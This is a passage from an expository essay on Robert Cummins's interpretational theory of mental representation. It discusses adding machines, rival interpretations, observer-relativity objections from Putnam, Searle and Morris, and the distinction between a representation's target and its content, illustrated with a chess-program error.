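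The degree of success also depends on which function one has in mind. Galileo's figures represent motions imperfectly, but they represent triangles and rectangles perfectly. Cummins uses this to avoid what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, a difficulty for theories on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. *Covariance II*, Cummins's chapter on Fodor, describes the problem. Suppose mice usually cause a certain internal state in you, but you can't tell mice from shrews, so shrews cause it too. The state seems to misrepresent shrews as mice. But mice and shrews both reliably cause it, so on the causal theory its content is "mouse or shrew", and your apparent mistake was correct. The same reasoning would make any apparent mistake correct.

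For Cummins, a system can perfectly simulate one function while imperfectly simulating another. You can describe an adding machine that sometimes goes wrong as a perfect simulator of some stranger function, but this doesn't undermine the explanation of how it adds, which depends only on how well it simulates addition. He suspected that defenders of the causal theory wouldn't want to use this reply, because they hoped to give each state a single content.

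Isolated errors are not a problem for the account. If a good calculator once shows "6" for 2 + 3, the display still stands for six, because that reading fits everything else the machine does, so the answer is wrong. Thorough error is a bigger problem, as one of Cummins's own examples shows. In *Mental Representation and Meaning* he objects to the similarity theory because followers of Ptolemy and of Copernicus imagined the planets' motions very differently. At least one side's picture was nothing like the real motions, yet both sides were plainly arguing about the planets. On the 1989 account, a model that simulates the planets very badly doesn't represent them, so it is hard to explain how it could be a false model of the planets. Cummins later gave up the idea that content depends on use. *Form and Content in Mental Representation* (Simms 2004) summarises his later view as the claim that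 content is intrinsic to the representation.

### Adding first, representing second

Cummins thought that a calculator "represents numbers because it adds". He allowed that there is also a sense in which it adds because it represents numbers, but he considered this less important. One objection is that if the machine's states represent numbers only because it adds, then the fact that they represent numbers can't explain how it adds. The computational theory of cognition was supposed to explain thinking by appeal to representations, and Cummins's account seems to rule out that explanation.

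Cummins accepted much of this. He wrote that it is "somewhat misleading" to speak of the explanatory role of representation here, because the explanation comes from simulation and interpretation. The program explains, without reference to numbers, why pressing certain keys causes a certain display, and the interpretation explains why doing this amounts to adding. "Representation" names the relation that the interpretation sets up between the machine's states and the numbers, and it adds no further explanation.

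Cummins compared an interpretation to a pair of glasses that filter out what doesn't matter. Someone who looks at a pool table through "Newton glasses" sees only an arrow for each ball, which starts at the ball's centre of gravity and shows its momentum by length and direction. Filtering out the balls' colours and numbers makes it easy to see the table as something that conserves momentum. The right interpretation of an adding machine similarly filters out everything except what one needs to see that it adds.

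This reply avoids the circle, because Cummins never uses the contents of the states to explain why the machine satisfies *g*. It is less clear whether the reply gives content a large enough role in explanation. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, grants that the adding machine gives a straightforward account of what it is for a state to carry information, namely that an interpretation assigns it a content. But she also wants to know how assigning contents helps to explain mental abilities. Cummins can answer that assigning contents connects a physical process with the ability we set out to explain. This won't satisfy anyone who hoped that content would help cause the process.

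### From adding to thinking

Cummins extends this account from calculating to thinking. For him, a system has a cognitive capacity if it instantiates a function whose arguments and values are propositions, related as premises are to a conclusion. Suppose a machine contains one symbol for "there are two lanterns" and another for "if there are two lanterns, the troops are coming by water". It responds to the shapes of these symbols by producing a third, which stands for "the troops are coming by water". Under this interpretation, the machine is reasoning. The interpreted function is now an inference instead of a sum, but the kind of representation is the same.

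Kukla (1992) argued in *Cognitive Models and Representation* that Cummins's account can't explain the difference between cognitive and non-cognitive systems, according to the abstract in the Diversity Reading List, an online catalogue of philosophical works. Cummins's notion of representation doesn't separate them, but he didn't want it to. Calculators represent numbers and have no beliefs, and much of the appeal of the computational theory is that we already understand representation from machines like these. The difference has to come from the function from inputs to outputs. A system counts as cognitive when its outputs are reasonable given its inputs, so one must be able to say which outputs would be reasonable.

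### The comparison with functional roles

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever has a certain role in causing behaviour and other mental states. The functional-role theory of content applies functionalism to representations. On this theory, something in your head is about cats because of what causes it and what it leads you to infer and do.

In the chapter on functional roles that follows *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins concedes that his view is "ontologically equivalent" to the functional-role view, in the sense that both assign the same contents to the same states. Suppose we could list all the roles that make up thinking about cats and other things, and a machine had states that filled them. The machine would then simulate the structure that the list describes, and an interpretation could map the state in the cat role onto cats. Conversely, if an interpretation shows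 that a machine simulates this structure, the machine's states must fill the roles.

He still thought that only his account explained why those states have contents. Students often complain that defining content by a state's role in reasoning is circular, since reasoning already involves content. Their teachers reply that all the roles can be defined at once, using only causes and effects. Cummins thought this reply was correct, but that the students had noticed that the definition doesn't explain why having a place in a structure of causes and effects should amount to having a meaning. Its defenders choose this structure because people have it, and they already assume that people have thoughts. Cummins starts instead with a function that has cats among its arguments or values. On his account, a state represents cats if the system simulates this function and the state's part in the simulation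 is to track cats. He described the functional-role approach as his own view "with about half the story missing".

### Stich's challenge

In 1983 the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed that computational psychology keep its programs but drop talk of content. He argued that a computer responds to the shapes of its symbols, whatever they stand for, so a description of the shapes is enough to explain what it does. William Ramsey sets out the argument in *Representation in classical computational theories*, a chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*. Stich also thought that when we say what other people believe, we rely on what we would say in their situation, so our descriptions are vague and work badly for people very unlike us, such as small children. In one of his examples, a woman called Mary runs out of a burning building. The smoke causes a state with a certain form, which combines with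 stored states of other forms to cause another state, which makes her leave. This explains her behavior without saying that any of the states is about fire.

Ramsey thinks the usual replies to Stich fail. Ned Block argued that if the finer detail of a description by shape makes it better than a description by content, then a chemical description would be better still, and there would be no psychology left. Ramsey answers that Stich stayed at the same level and asked which properties of the symbols psychologists should use to classify them. Zenon Pylyshyn argued that we need contents to show that people are rational. But running from a fire is rational by most standards, and Stich's account explains why Mary does it. If "rational" means "acting on beliefs and desires", Pylyshyn has assumed what he needed to prove.

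Cummins's reply is better because he agrees with Stich about the causes. He thinks the challenge comes from functionalism, which treats mental states as links between a stimulus and a response. On that view, meaning adds nothing to the links. *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* (Aydede 1998) gives this diagnosis some support by arguing that Stich's theory has exactly the same structure as functionalism about narrow content, the aspect of content that depends only on what is in the head. For Cummins, content serves to map a physical process onto another process and so show that the machine is adding or reasoning.

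An adding machine that uses decimal numerals and one that uses binary have different keys, displays and steps. They satisfy different functions, and a description in terms of shapes would treat them as unrelated devices. Both machines add, but to see this you have to map their states onto numbers. Stich could reply that a science of the mind doesn't need to group systems in this way. This is hard to believe about calculators, since adding is what we wanted to explain.

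Stich has said that his own account doesn't fit well with connectionist models, which may have no symbols whose shapes could explain what the models do. A version of his challenge still applies to these models, because one can work out every output from the arithmetic alone, and Cummins's reply applies to them too.

### The specification problem

Everything so far depends on having an upper span. We can define addition without mentioning any device that adds, and then ask whether a particular machine simulates it. The computational theory likewise needs a definition of thinking that doesn't mention any device that thinks. Cummins called the problem of providing one the specification problem, and he came to regard it as the hardest part of the theory.

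Specifying the function a system should simulate is easiest where there is already a science. A computer programmed to use Galileo's geometry would derive propositions about motion from other propositions about motion, and the laws of mechanics would give the function it ought to simulate. Heat also suits such a program, because there are laws that describe it in its own terms. Clothes obey the laws of physics and economics, but there are no laws of clothing. There are rules about what to iron and what to wear to a funeral, but Cummins doubted that anyone could compile them into a program that dressed people as sensibly as they dress themselves. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had suggested that experts in such matters rely on examples instead of rules. Cummins feared that recognising a face and finding your way home are also more like clothing than like mechanics. If so, these abilities have no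 independent function to serve as the upper span.

He thought this would leave only one way to say what these abilities are: pointing at people and saying "what they do". A system would then count as recognising faces if we couldn't tell its performance apart from a person's, which is close to Alan Turing's 1950 idea of a thinking machine. But this removes the advantage Cummins claimed over functional-role theories, because his own account also begins with people for any ability we can identify only by pointing at them.

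He also thought that the lack of a specification would delay the building of such systems, because without an analysis to work from there is only trial and error, which he called nature's way, and slow. Engineers have since avoided this problem by training neural networks on labelled pictures of faces. But finding out what a network's internal states s-represent still requires knowing which function it simulates, and the training examples don't determine that, because many different functions give the right answer for every picture in the training set.

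## Why more than one interpretation fits, and whether that makes content observer-relative

Even when we know exactly which function a machine simulates, Cummins's account needs an interpretation to connect the machine's states with that function's arguments and values. Usually more than one interpretation makes his formula true. Some of these are silly, and he spent several pages of *Interpretational Semantics* looking for a rule to exclude them.

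### When the interpretation does the work

The simplest rule for interpretation would allow any one-to-one mapping, which pairs items so that each has exactly one partner. Under this rule, every adding machine is also a multiplying machine. You can pair each addition fact with the multiplication fact about the same two numbers, so that 2 + 3 = 5 goes with 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 + 3 = 4 goes with 1 × 3 = 3. Combining this pairing with an interpretation that connects the machine to addition gives an interpretation that connects it to multiplication. But designing calculators that multiply as well as add was a real achievement, so the rule must be wrong.

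To multiply 1 by 3 on an adding machine, you would enter the two numbers, see a "4" and read it as 3. After entering 2 and 2, you would have to read the same "4" as 4. Cummins calls this cheating on two counts. The interpretation ignores the display. It also contains the function that the machine is supposed to instantiate, so you need a second system (typically yourself, with pencil and paper) to compute it.

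A stricter rule would require an isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping that preserves structure. Zero times any number is zero, but no number stays the same whatever you add to it. Addition and multiplication therefore have different structures, and the adding machine no longer counts as a multiplying machine. This result depends on including zero, though. If you read each number *n* on an adding machine as a 1 followed by *n* zeros, then 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, and the machine multiplies powers of ten perfectly. Slide rules work on this principle, and they are an accepted way to multiply.

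Cummins himself objected to the stricter rule because addition is isomorphic to the function 2π(x + y). If you enter 2 and 3 on an adding machine and multiply the displayed 5 by 2π, you get about 31.4, the right value. But the machine only did the addition. He concluded that the only interesting kind of interpretation is *direct* interpretation, in which the system computes the function without the interpreter's help.

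Cummins admitted that he didn't know how to define directness. A direct interpretation, it seems, must not compute the function itself or ignore the display, but both conditions are easy to get around. An adding machine can take only finitely many inputs, so someone could work out all the products in advance and print them in a table. A person using the table wouldn't have to multiply anything, though one could reply that looking things up in a table is also a kind of computing. To get around the second condition, you could read the machine as a multiplier except when it shows "5", which you read as "no answer". You would then have to look at the display every time, though what it showed would hardly ever matter.

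Some legitimate interpretations are hard to use. A machine that adds in base 3 shows 27 + 15 = 42 as 1000 + 120 = 1120. If you are used to decimals, translating these numerals may be as hard as doing the sum, but Cummins wasn't prepared to say that the machine doesn't add. He also thought that someone might practise the multiplication reading until it felt like reading the answer off the display. He therefore suggested that the directness of an interpretation should depend on its "complexity (or something)" rather than on how hard the reader has to work.

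He didn't develop this suggestion, but it has some promise. The ordinary interpretation of an eight-digit calculator needs only ten digits and a rule about their places. The table of products would need an entry for each pair of numbers you could enter, or about ten million billion. You could replace the table with a short rule for multiplying, but then the interpretation would again contain the function. But the length of a description depends on the language you write it in, and someone could invent a language with a single word for the cheating interpretation. We would need a reason not to use that language.

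Cummins assumed that the problem has a solution. He argued that the standard explanation of how machines add is correct and presupposes a nontrivial notion of interpretation, so there must be such a notion. He left it to others to fill the hole or to widen it "enough to sink the ship". His argument is a good reason to believe that a machine that multiplies differs from an adding machine with a cheating reader, but not that the difference is independent of people. Cummins himself remarked that directness was beginning to look "rather subjective".

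### Richard Nixon in the adding machine

Even direct interpretations can give absurd contents. Cummins imagines a function that is like addition except that Richard Nixon replaces the number five, so 2 plus 3 is Nixon, and 4 plus Nixon is 9. An adding machine simulates this function perfectly if you read "5" as Nixon and everything else as usual. This interpretation is direct because you only have to look at the display, without calculating anything. So it seems that calculators usually represent numbers but sometimes represent Richard Nixon.

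Cummins replied that "5" doesn't track Nixon. The areas in Galileo's diagram vary with the distances that real bodies travel, but nothing in the machine varies with what happens to Nixon. Only the strange function connects them, and someone "cooked up" that function for the purpose. Cummins was embarrassed to have no general account of which functions are cooked up.

But nothing happens to the number five either. It has a place in arithmetic, and Nixon has the same place in the cooked-up function. The difference is probably that we can define addition without copying another function, whereas we define the cooked-up function by copying addition and changing one name. This is a sensible reason to prefer addition, but it concerns how we specify functions, and the machine is the same in either case.

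Some rival contents aren't contrived in this way. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to give each expression in a formal language its own code number. So for any function on those expressions, there is a numerical function that maps the code numbers of its arguments to the code numbers of its values. A machine that infers from two lanterns that the troops are coming by water also computes, under another interpretation, one very large number from others. Cummins granted that it does both. Nobody would be interested in the numbers, but the machine simulates the numerical function as well as it simulates the reasoning.

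### A device with four states

Suppose a device has four states, A, B, C and D. You put in two of them and it responds with one, according to this table:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A | B | C | D |
| **B** | B | C | D | A |
| **C** | C | D | A | B |
| **D** | D | A | B | C |

If you read A, B, C and D as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the device does addition modulo 4, which means adding as usual and subtracting 4 whenever the result is 4 or more. For example, B and D give A, and 1 + 3 = 4, which becomes 0.

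We can also read A, B, C and D as 0, 3, 2 and 1. B and D still give A, because 3 + 1 also becomes 0. B and B give C, because 3 + 3 = 6, which becomes 2. B and C give D, because 3 + 2 = 5, which becomes 1. All sixteen entries in the table fit this reading.

No other reading with these four numbers works if each state stands for the same number as an input and as an output. A and A give A, so A must stand for 0, the only number that doesn't change when you double it. C and C also give A, so C must be 2, the only other number whose double becomes 0. That leaves 1 and 3 for B and D, and either order works.

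A device that adds modulo a prime number *p* has more readings. Take one correct reading and multiply every number in it by the same *k*, where *k* is anything from 1 to *p* − 1, again reducing the result modulo *p*. The new reading is also correct because *kn* + *km* = *k*(*n* + *m*). For *p* = 5 and *k* = 2, the states that stood for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 now stand for 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3. There are *p* − 1 such readings, so a device that adds modulo 5 has four and one that adds modulo 113 has 112. (If the modulus isn't prime, *k* can't share a factor with it, or two states would get the same number. This is why there are only two readings for 4.)

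Requiring directness doesn't help us choose between the two readings of the four-state device, because each is a list of four pairs that neither computes the function nor ignores the output. We also can't object that one of the functions is contrived, since the device adds modulo 4 on both readings. They differ only in which number B stands for.

One could settle this by printing numbers on the buttons and the display, and a single label would be enough. If B is "1", then C must be 2, because B and B give C, and that leaves 3 for D. The label sets which reading people use, but it doesn't reveal a fact that was already there. You could swap the labels "1" and "3" on both the buttons and the display, and the device would still always give the right answer, but if you swapped them only on the buttons, 1 + 2 would give "1".

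The labels on a device's buttons and display don't completely settle how to interpret its inner states. Suppose each button causes an inner state, the device combines the inner states according to the table, and the result causes a display. You would naturally read the inner state caused by the "1" button as 1, but you could also read it as 3, by supposing that the first step multiplies each number by 3, the middle step adds, and the last step multiplies by 3 again. The last step undoes the first because 3 × 3 = 9, which is 1 modulo 4. This interpretation is right at every step, but it is more complicated than the natural one, so it is less direct if directness depends on complexity.

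Two equally simple readings can also attribute different functions to the same device. Some electronic components output a high voltage only when both of their inputs are high. Such a component computes "and" if a high voltage means "true", but it computes "or" if a low voltage means "true", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

### Whether use picks out one content

Cummins considered narrowing down the interpretations by asking what the system uses its states for. An egg in a recipe could stand for a number, but nobody uses it that way, and this seems to be why eggs aren't representations. Perhaps a state has one particular content because the system uses it to represent one particular thing. Cummins attributed versions of this idea to Millikan and to Fred Dretske, another philosopher who explained representation by function.

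If "use" means use in a computation, he argued, it adds nothing new. When a system uses the result of one step as input to another, the two steps are parts of a larger computation, which we then have to interpret. This is harder than interpreting either step alone, because the interpretation has to make sense of all the steps at once. But if one interpretation fits the whole, others will too, such as the one in terms of code numbers.

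Cummins thought that evolution was no more help. If two interpretations fit a system equally well, attributing either content to it picks out the same physical structure. Natural selection can respond only to that structure, so it can't have favoured one content over the other. He imagined a robot that picks up rubbish. It will do just as well if it "thinks" it is simulating some numerical function as if it "thinks" it is simulating the things around it, provided that the function and those things have the same structure.

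This argument is less convincing against Millikan's account of the bee's dance. The code number of a flower's location has the same place in a structure as the location, but the number played no part in feeding bees. Millikan's account requires only that flowers, and not numbers, help explain why the dances survived, so it doesn't need selection to respond to contents. It therefore seems to rule out the numerical readings, though it is less clear that it can decide between "flowers", "nectar" and "food", since all three were present together.

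Cummins also denied that taking a system's surroundings into account would leave only one interpretation. The philosopher Gilbert Harman counted a state's connections with things outside the head as part of its role, which others called a "long-armed" role. Cummins replied that an organism together with its environment is just a bigger system to interpret. Acceptable interpretations will be harder to find, but if there is one there will be many. He added that the surroundings can't single out a content unless there is a single best way to describe them, which he doubted. Mechanics describes an organism and its environment in the same terms, but those terms don't include cats or shirts.

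### Relative to what?

Critics of Cummins have sometimes treated three different claims as one. The first is that many interpretations fit the same system. Cummins accepts this and calls the resulting contents "cheap". The second is that a state has a content only relative to a function and an interpretation. He accepts this too, and says it makes no sense to ask what a state s-represents without mentioning a function. The third, the charge of observer-relativity, is that a state has its content only relative to an observer who chooses to read it that way.

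The third claim doesn't follow from the other two. Manchester is north of London and south of Edinburgh. Whether it is north or south depends on the place you compare it with, but its being north of London doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. In the same way, state B of the four-state device stands for 1 under one interpretation and 3 under the other. Both facts would hold if nobody had ever seen the device, and everyone who does the sums will agree about them, though an observer chooses which one to mention.

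But Cummins excludes interpretations that aren't direct and functions that someone has cooked up. If we can only explain these exclusions by saying which interpretations people find natural, then people partly determine what a machine represents, and the third claim is true. So it matters that he left directness undefined. He seems to have seen the danger, since he wanted directness to depend on the interpretation and not on "what an interpreter has to do". The danger is small for the four-state device, because the two readings are equally good by any sensible standard, and we can say that the device adds without choosing between them. It is greater for the claim that adding machines don't multiply, which depends on a standard that nobody has supplied.

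### The critics and the role of counterfactuals

Goel (1992), in *Are Computational Explanations Vacuous?*, states the general charge that the content of a computational system isn't genuine, because it is "ascribed to the system by an external observer". If an observer can ascribe content to a calculator, there seems to be no reason she can't ascribe it to anything, which would make the notion of content empty.

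Hilary Putnam had given an argument of this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a program alternates between two states, X and Y. A rock changes slightly all the time, so over six minutes it is in a different physical state in each minute. Let "X" mean being in any of the states the rock was in during the first, third and fifth minutes, and let "Y" mean being in any of the others. The rock then alternated between X and Y, as the program requires. The same method works for longer and more complicated programs, so it seems that a rock runs them all. Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, where he said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

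Cummins's fourth condition for being an adding machine answers this, because it is a counterfactual, a claim about what *would* happen if someone pressed certain keys. The interpretation of the rock, which we made up afterwards, covers only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done if it had started differently. The usual interpretation of an eight-digit calculator has to be right for about ten million billion pairs of numbers, nearly all of which nobody will ever enter. A wall would be very unlikely to meet this standard for addition, let alone for WordStar.

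Counterfactuals don't remove every unwanted reading, though. Both readings of the four-state device are right about every possible input, as is the reading of "5" as Nixon. The table of products also gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. So the fourth condition deals with Goel's worry that we could ascribe any content to any system, but we still need directness to rule out the fake multiplier.

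Apart from his argument about walls, Searle objected that minds have "intrinsic mental content", whereas a program consists only of rules for manipulating symbols by their form. In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, a person who knows no Chinese follows such rules and produces good answers in Chinese without understanding a word. On this view, your belief that there are two lanterns is about lanterns and nothing else, so its content doesn't depend on choosing one interpretation among many. Cummins could accept much of this, because he didn't claim that s-representation is the content of thought. He wrote that the kind of meaning computational theories need isn't the kind that thoughts have "anymore than entropy is history".

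Michael Morris made the most direct attack on Cummins's view in *Why there are no mental representations* (1991), arguing that the view defeats itself when properly developed. He thought mental representations could be saved only by adopting an instrumentalism like Daniel Dennett's, on which, roughly, a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer is a good way to predict what it will do. He also rejected instrumentalism, and concluded that cognitive science can manage without mental representations.

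The crucial premise is about how we group a machine's states before we interpret them. Each "5" that appears on a calculator is a separate event, and an interpretation gives them all the same content. Morris argued that unless we appeal to meaning, we can only stipulate which events belong together. If he is right, content depends on the interpreter's decision about what counts as the same symbol, even before she assigns any numbers.

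In *Form, interpretation, and the uniqueness of content*, Cummins (1991) replied that Morris had misinterpreted him, and he tried to refute this premise. He denied that his view makes content a matter of stipulation and therefore useless for explaining cognition. Morris (1992) defended the premise again in *Beyond interpretation*.

The 1989 account suggests a way to resist Morris. Two occurrences of state B belong together because combining either one with any given state leads the device to the same next state. This is a causal fact that no one has to stipulate. But calling the next states "the same" requires a way to group them too. This isn't viciously circular in a device whose states affect one another, since we can look for a grouping that works for all the states at once. More than one grouping may work, however, and the argument about rival interpretations would then apply to the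 groupings.

Some critics accept that content is relative to observers and try to keep computation free of it. In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst defends the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, which doesn't define computation in terms of representation. He argues that bringing in representation makes computation observer-relative, so anyone who wants an objective account should leave it out. Cummins had already partly separated computation from representation, because a machine satisfies the function from key presses to displays whatever anyone takes them to stand for. But on Dewhurst's view, it isn't an objective fact that the machine is adding numbers. That is a lot to give up if content is relative only to a mapping, not to an observer.

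*Mental Representation and Meaning*, a 1990 conference paper that shares its title with a text by Cummins but is not by him, surveys the objections of Searle, Putnam and John Heil. It draws the milder conclusion that mental representation, like public symbols, works relative to a community's practices of interpretation. This view fits Revere's lanterns but not the frog's motion detector.

### Why cheap contents might do no harm

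Cummins's main defence is his reply to the disjunction problem, that rival contents don't spoil explanations. If you add 250 and 100 on a calculator, the 350 on the display could be an amount in pounds or in pence. Both readings fit, and you don't have to choose between them to understand how the machine adds.

This is a good defence if we already know which capacity we want to explain. It is less useful if we start with an internal state and ask what it stands for, because the answer is a long list. Egan is less troubled by this, since she regards the contents that suit a particular explanation, such as "edge" in a theory of vision, as a gloss that theorists add to make a mathematical theory easier to follow. Cummins is stricter, because for him a state that plays no part in a good enough simulation of cats can't represent cats, even if it would be helpful to say it does.

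Ramsey defended a version of Cummins's view in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Its opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, compares representations with the solid spheres that astronomers once thought carried the stars. In Ptolemy's system, the spheres explained how the stars kept their positions as they moved around the Earth. Copernicus no longer needed them for this, because he held that the Earth turned and the stars were still, but he kept them anyway. Ramsey thinks that representations have a real explanatory role in classical theories, which treat thinking as symbol manipulation, and that connectionists and neuroscientists mostly use the word for things that don't have that role.

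He defends two kinds of representation in the third chapter, *Two notions of representation in the classical computational framework*. One is the input or output of a step in an analysis, such as the carried digit in a sum. The other is an element of an internal model, which stands for something as a mark on a map stands for a town. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, describes the general idea behind this second kind, that something is a representation because it functions as a model of another system. An animal that finds its way home by an internal map uses that map whether or not a scientist is watching. This is a reply to the charge of observer-relativity, because the animal itself uses the representation.

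In a review of the book, Sprevak picks out two conditions that Ramsey sets for mental representations. They must have "non-derived intentionality", which means that, unlike road signs, they don't get their content from someone else's interpretation. They must also have causes and effects. Being part of a model that the system uses is a plausible way to meet both conditions, but it doesn't follow that the model has only one content. Ramsey made a similar distinction in an online discussion of the book, below the review *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*. He said that how something functions as a representation is a different question from what determines its content, and that his book was mostly about the first question.

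Piccinini, who wrote that review, doubted that representations of inputs and outputs, or models, were enough without the kind of representation that Ramsey rejected. On the rejected view, which comes from Dretske, a state represents something because it carries information about it and the system uses that information. Ramsey thinks such a state is no more a representation than any other link in a causal chain.

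The four-state device makes Piccinini's doubt easier to assess. Suppose a robot uses it to keep track of which way it is facing, with A for north and C for south. The table fits equally well if B is east and D is west, or the other way round, because the two readings are mirror images. But if the device is connected to the robot's wheels, and the robot reliably ends up facing north by turning a quarter circle anticlockwise whenever the device is in state B, then B goes with east, not west. Other readings remain, since B also goes with a certain position of the wheels and with the code number for "east". Cummins would say that these don't matter to the explanation of how the robot finds north, and he seems to be right here. The choice between east and west does matter to that explanation, though, and the device's internal structure alone couldn't settle it.

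## What a representation says and what it is used for

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins argued that the way a system uses a state does not settle what the state represents. The robot that keeps track of its heading seems to show the opposite, since we could tell whether state B stands for east or west only by looking at its wheels. On Cummins's view, the way a system uses a state on some occasion settles what the state is *supposed* to represent, which may differ from what it does represent. He thought theories of representation had trouble with misrepresentation because they left no room for this difference.

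### A mistake at chess

Cummins imagines a program playing White in a chess endgame. It stores each position as a grid with one cell per square, each holding either a piece or a zero. White has a king, a bishop and a knight against Black's lone king. The program searches for a reply in case Black's king moves into the corner. There is a danger of stalemate, a draw in which the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move. So the program examines a line of play in which White's king steps back and Black's king comes out of the corner again. To evaluate this line, it needs a representation of the resulting position, which Cummins calls P2.

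Suppose the program instead builds a grid that shows a different position, P3, which is a stalemate. It evaluates stepping back as leading to a draw and rejects the move. The grid accurately depicts P3, but it is an error because the program built it to represent P2.

Cummins calls P2 the grid's target on this occasion and P3 its content. Error is a mismatch between the two, so it is possible only if they can vary independently. If the target fixed the content, the grid would represent P2 whatever was in its cells. If the content fixed the target, the target would be P3, and the grid would represent it correctly.

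In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, you see crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The target is the newspaper, the content is a cat, and the vehicle is some state of your brain.

### What fixes a target

Cummins uses the word *intender* for a mechanism whose function is to represent some particular thing. In a chess program, whatever stores grids in the variable CURRENT_POSITION is an intender, and its target is the current position. The rest of the program treats the grid it finds there as the current position, even if the grid shows something else. The function of the mechanism and the state of the world fix the target together, since the program's design makes the current position the target but the game determines what that position is. (The word "intender" doesn't imply that anything has conscious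 intentions.)

The same representation can therefore be right in one intender and wrong in another. After training, Pavlov's dog hears a bell and forms a representation of food. This is correct in a mechanism for representing what is about to happen, but it would be an error in one for representing the sound the dog is hearing.

Cummins prefers to say that the target depends on the system's design, specifically on what the rest of the system treats a representation from that source as representing. He rejects the view that the target is whatever the system needs to represent to succeed, because success depends on many other things. If the chess program misrepresents the result of a bad move and rejects the move for that reason, the misrepresentation has helped it but is still a mistake.

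A representation's content can't determine its target either, even if the content is about targets. When you read the sentence "My target is the Eiffel Tower", your brain produces a representation of what it means. The target of that representation is the sentence's meaning, not the Eiffel Tower.

Intenders can also contain other intenders. The chess program might have one variable for the line of play it is evaluating and another for the position that results. Changing the first changes the target of the second. This allows a system with a few built-in mechanisms to have an unlimited number of targets.

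### True but wrong

A true representation can be the wrong one to use. Cummins gives the example of a student who learns that letters are easier to recognise in words than alone, and that the same holds for the wider class of words and pronounceable non-words. She remembers only the first fact. When an exam question asks which statement best describes the effect, she chooses that one and gets the question wrong, although the statement is true. A false representation can also be the right one to use. A proof by contradiction begins by supposing something false, and supposing a truth instead would be a mistake.

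Most representations aren't true or false. The grid that shows P3 represents an arrangement of pieces, and there is a claim about where the pieces are only when the program applies the grid to a target. Here the target is the position at the end of this line, so the claim is that this position is P3. If the program stored the same grid in CURRENT_POSITION, the claim would be that the current position is P3. Cummins calls the use of a representation for a target an *application*, and he treats a belief as an application with a certain role in the system's reasoning.

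A system can believe something without containing any representation of what it believes. The program believes that the position at the end of the line is P3, but none of its data structures has that proposition as its content, because the grid supplies half of that content and the variable supplies the other half. Two systems can also hold the same belief using different representations. One has a mechanism for representing what is in the basket, which produces a representation of the cat. The other has a mechanism for representing where the cat is, which produces a representation of the basket. Both believe that the cat is in the basket, but they can make different errors.

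### The argument against use

In the book, Cummins argues mainly against the theory that a representation's content is its role in a system's reasoning. In 1989 he had described this theory as his own with half of it missing, so he was partly arguing against his own earlier view. He also defends it from the common objection that if meaning depends on role, two people who differ in any belief can't mean the same thing by anything. He replies that the role can include everything the system *could* infer from a representation, given how it is built, and this doesn't change with what the system believes.

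Cummins himself objects, in *More about Error* and the chapter after it, that the theory rules out error. Suppose the grid's role in the program is all that fixes its content. When the program rejected White's move, we wanted to say that it had used the grid wrongly. But that use is part of the grid's role, so it helps fix the grid's content. We could equally say that the program was playing another game, which Cummins calls "schess", and had just made an excellent move in it. Any evidence that the program has misrepresented a position is then better evidence that we have misread the grid.

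If we identify a representation's content with what a system applies it to when using it correctly, we need a way to say which uses are correct without already knowing the content, and that is difficult. Cummins thinks that all the theories then taken seriously take this approach, including causal theories, on which the correct uses are those of a successful detector.

He considers several ways of doing so. One is to count only the uses a rational system would make. But what is rational for a system depends on what it can represent, and cognitive scientists wanted to explain rationality by representation, not the other way round. Another is to follow linguists, who set aside slips caused by tiredness or limited memory when they describe what a speaker knows about her language. This doesn't help much, because a mind that is working perfectly can still reach a false conclusion from misleading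 evidence.

Cummins gives most attention to evolution. He adapts an idea of Millikan's and considers the proposal that the correct uses are those that helped the mechanism's ancestors survive. He makes three objections:

1. Useful and correct uses can come apart. A trout that treats every small dark speck as an insect may do very well if enough of the specks are insects and the others are harmless.
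2. If flies and specks always occur together in a frog's surroundings, a state that means "fly" and a state that means "speck" will be equally useful.
3. The proposal has the explanation backwards. A rat's internal map of a maze is useful because it has the same layout as the maze. It doesn't have that layout because it is useful.

### Why error matters

Someone could accept all this and give up the idea of error. The program would then be a faulty chess player on one reading and a perfect schess player on another. Cummins writes in a note that he took this view in 1989, "I blush to admit", but had come to think that it gave up too much.

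If you give Sherlock Holmes false information, he will name the wrong culprit even though his reasoning is flawless. We can explain this only if we can separate the quality of his information from the quality of his reasoning. If what a representation means depends on everything he does with it, we can't separate them, and we would have to call him a bad reasoner. But then his success in other cases would be puzzling.

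The same separation helps to explain why inaccuracy can be useful. A field mouse has to recognise hawks quickly, and most of the large birds it sees are crows. A fast system that often mistakes crows for hawks, but never hawks for crows, makes more errors than a slow and careful one, but may still be better for the mouse. In *More about Error*, Cummins also distinguishes *forced* errors, which a system can't avoid because none of its representations fits the target. For example, the philosopher Immanuel Kant held that we can only picture space as Euclid described it. If so, and if physical space isn't quite Euclidean, then every picture we form of it is slightly wrong. A use theorist can't call these pictures wrong, because if people have only ever applied them to non-Euclidean space, she has to conclude that they are non-Euclidean.

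Cummins also thinks that use theories make explanations by content empty. If having a certain content just *is* leading to certain behaviour, we can't explain the behaviour by citing the content. He compares this to chemical valence. If valence merely summarises which elements combine and in what proportions, we can't explain why oxygen combines with two hydrogens by citing its valence. *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008) makes the same objection to most philosophical definitions of "function", which is awkward for Cummins because his targets depend on functions.

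The argument is strong against a theory on which every use helps to fix content, but weaker against one on which a general rule fixes the content of many representations at once, because a single use can break the rule. The schess problem could also recur for targets. To say that the grid was an error, we have to know that the program's target was a position in chess. For a program, the author's design settles this. For the unit that missed the car in the snow, Cummins's theory would treat what the engineers wanted and what training favoured as two different targets, and the unit would be in error relative to only one of them.

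### Content as shared structure

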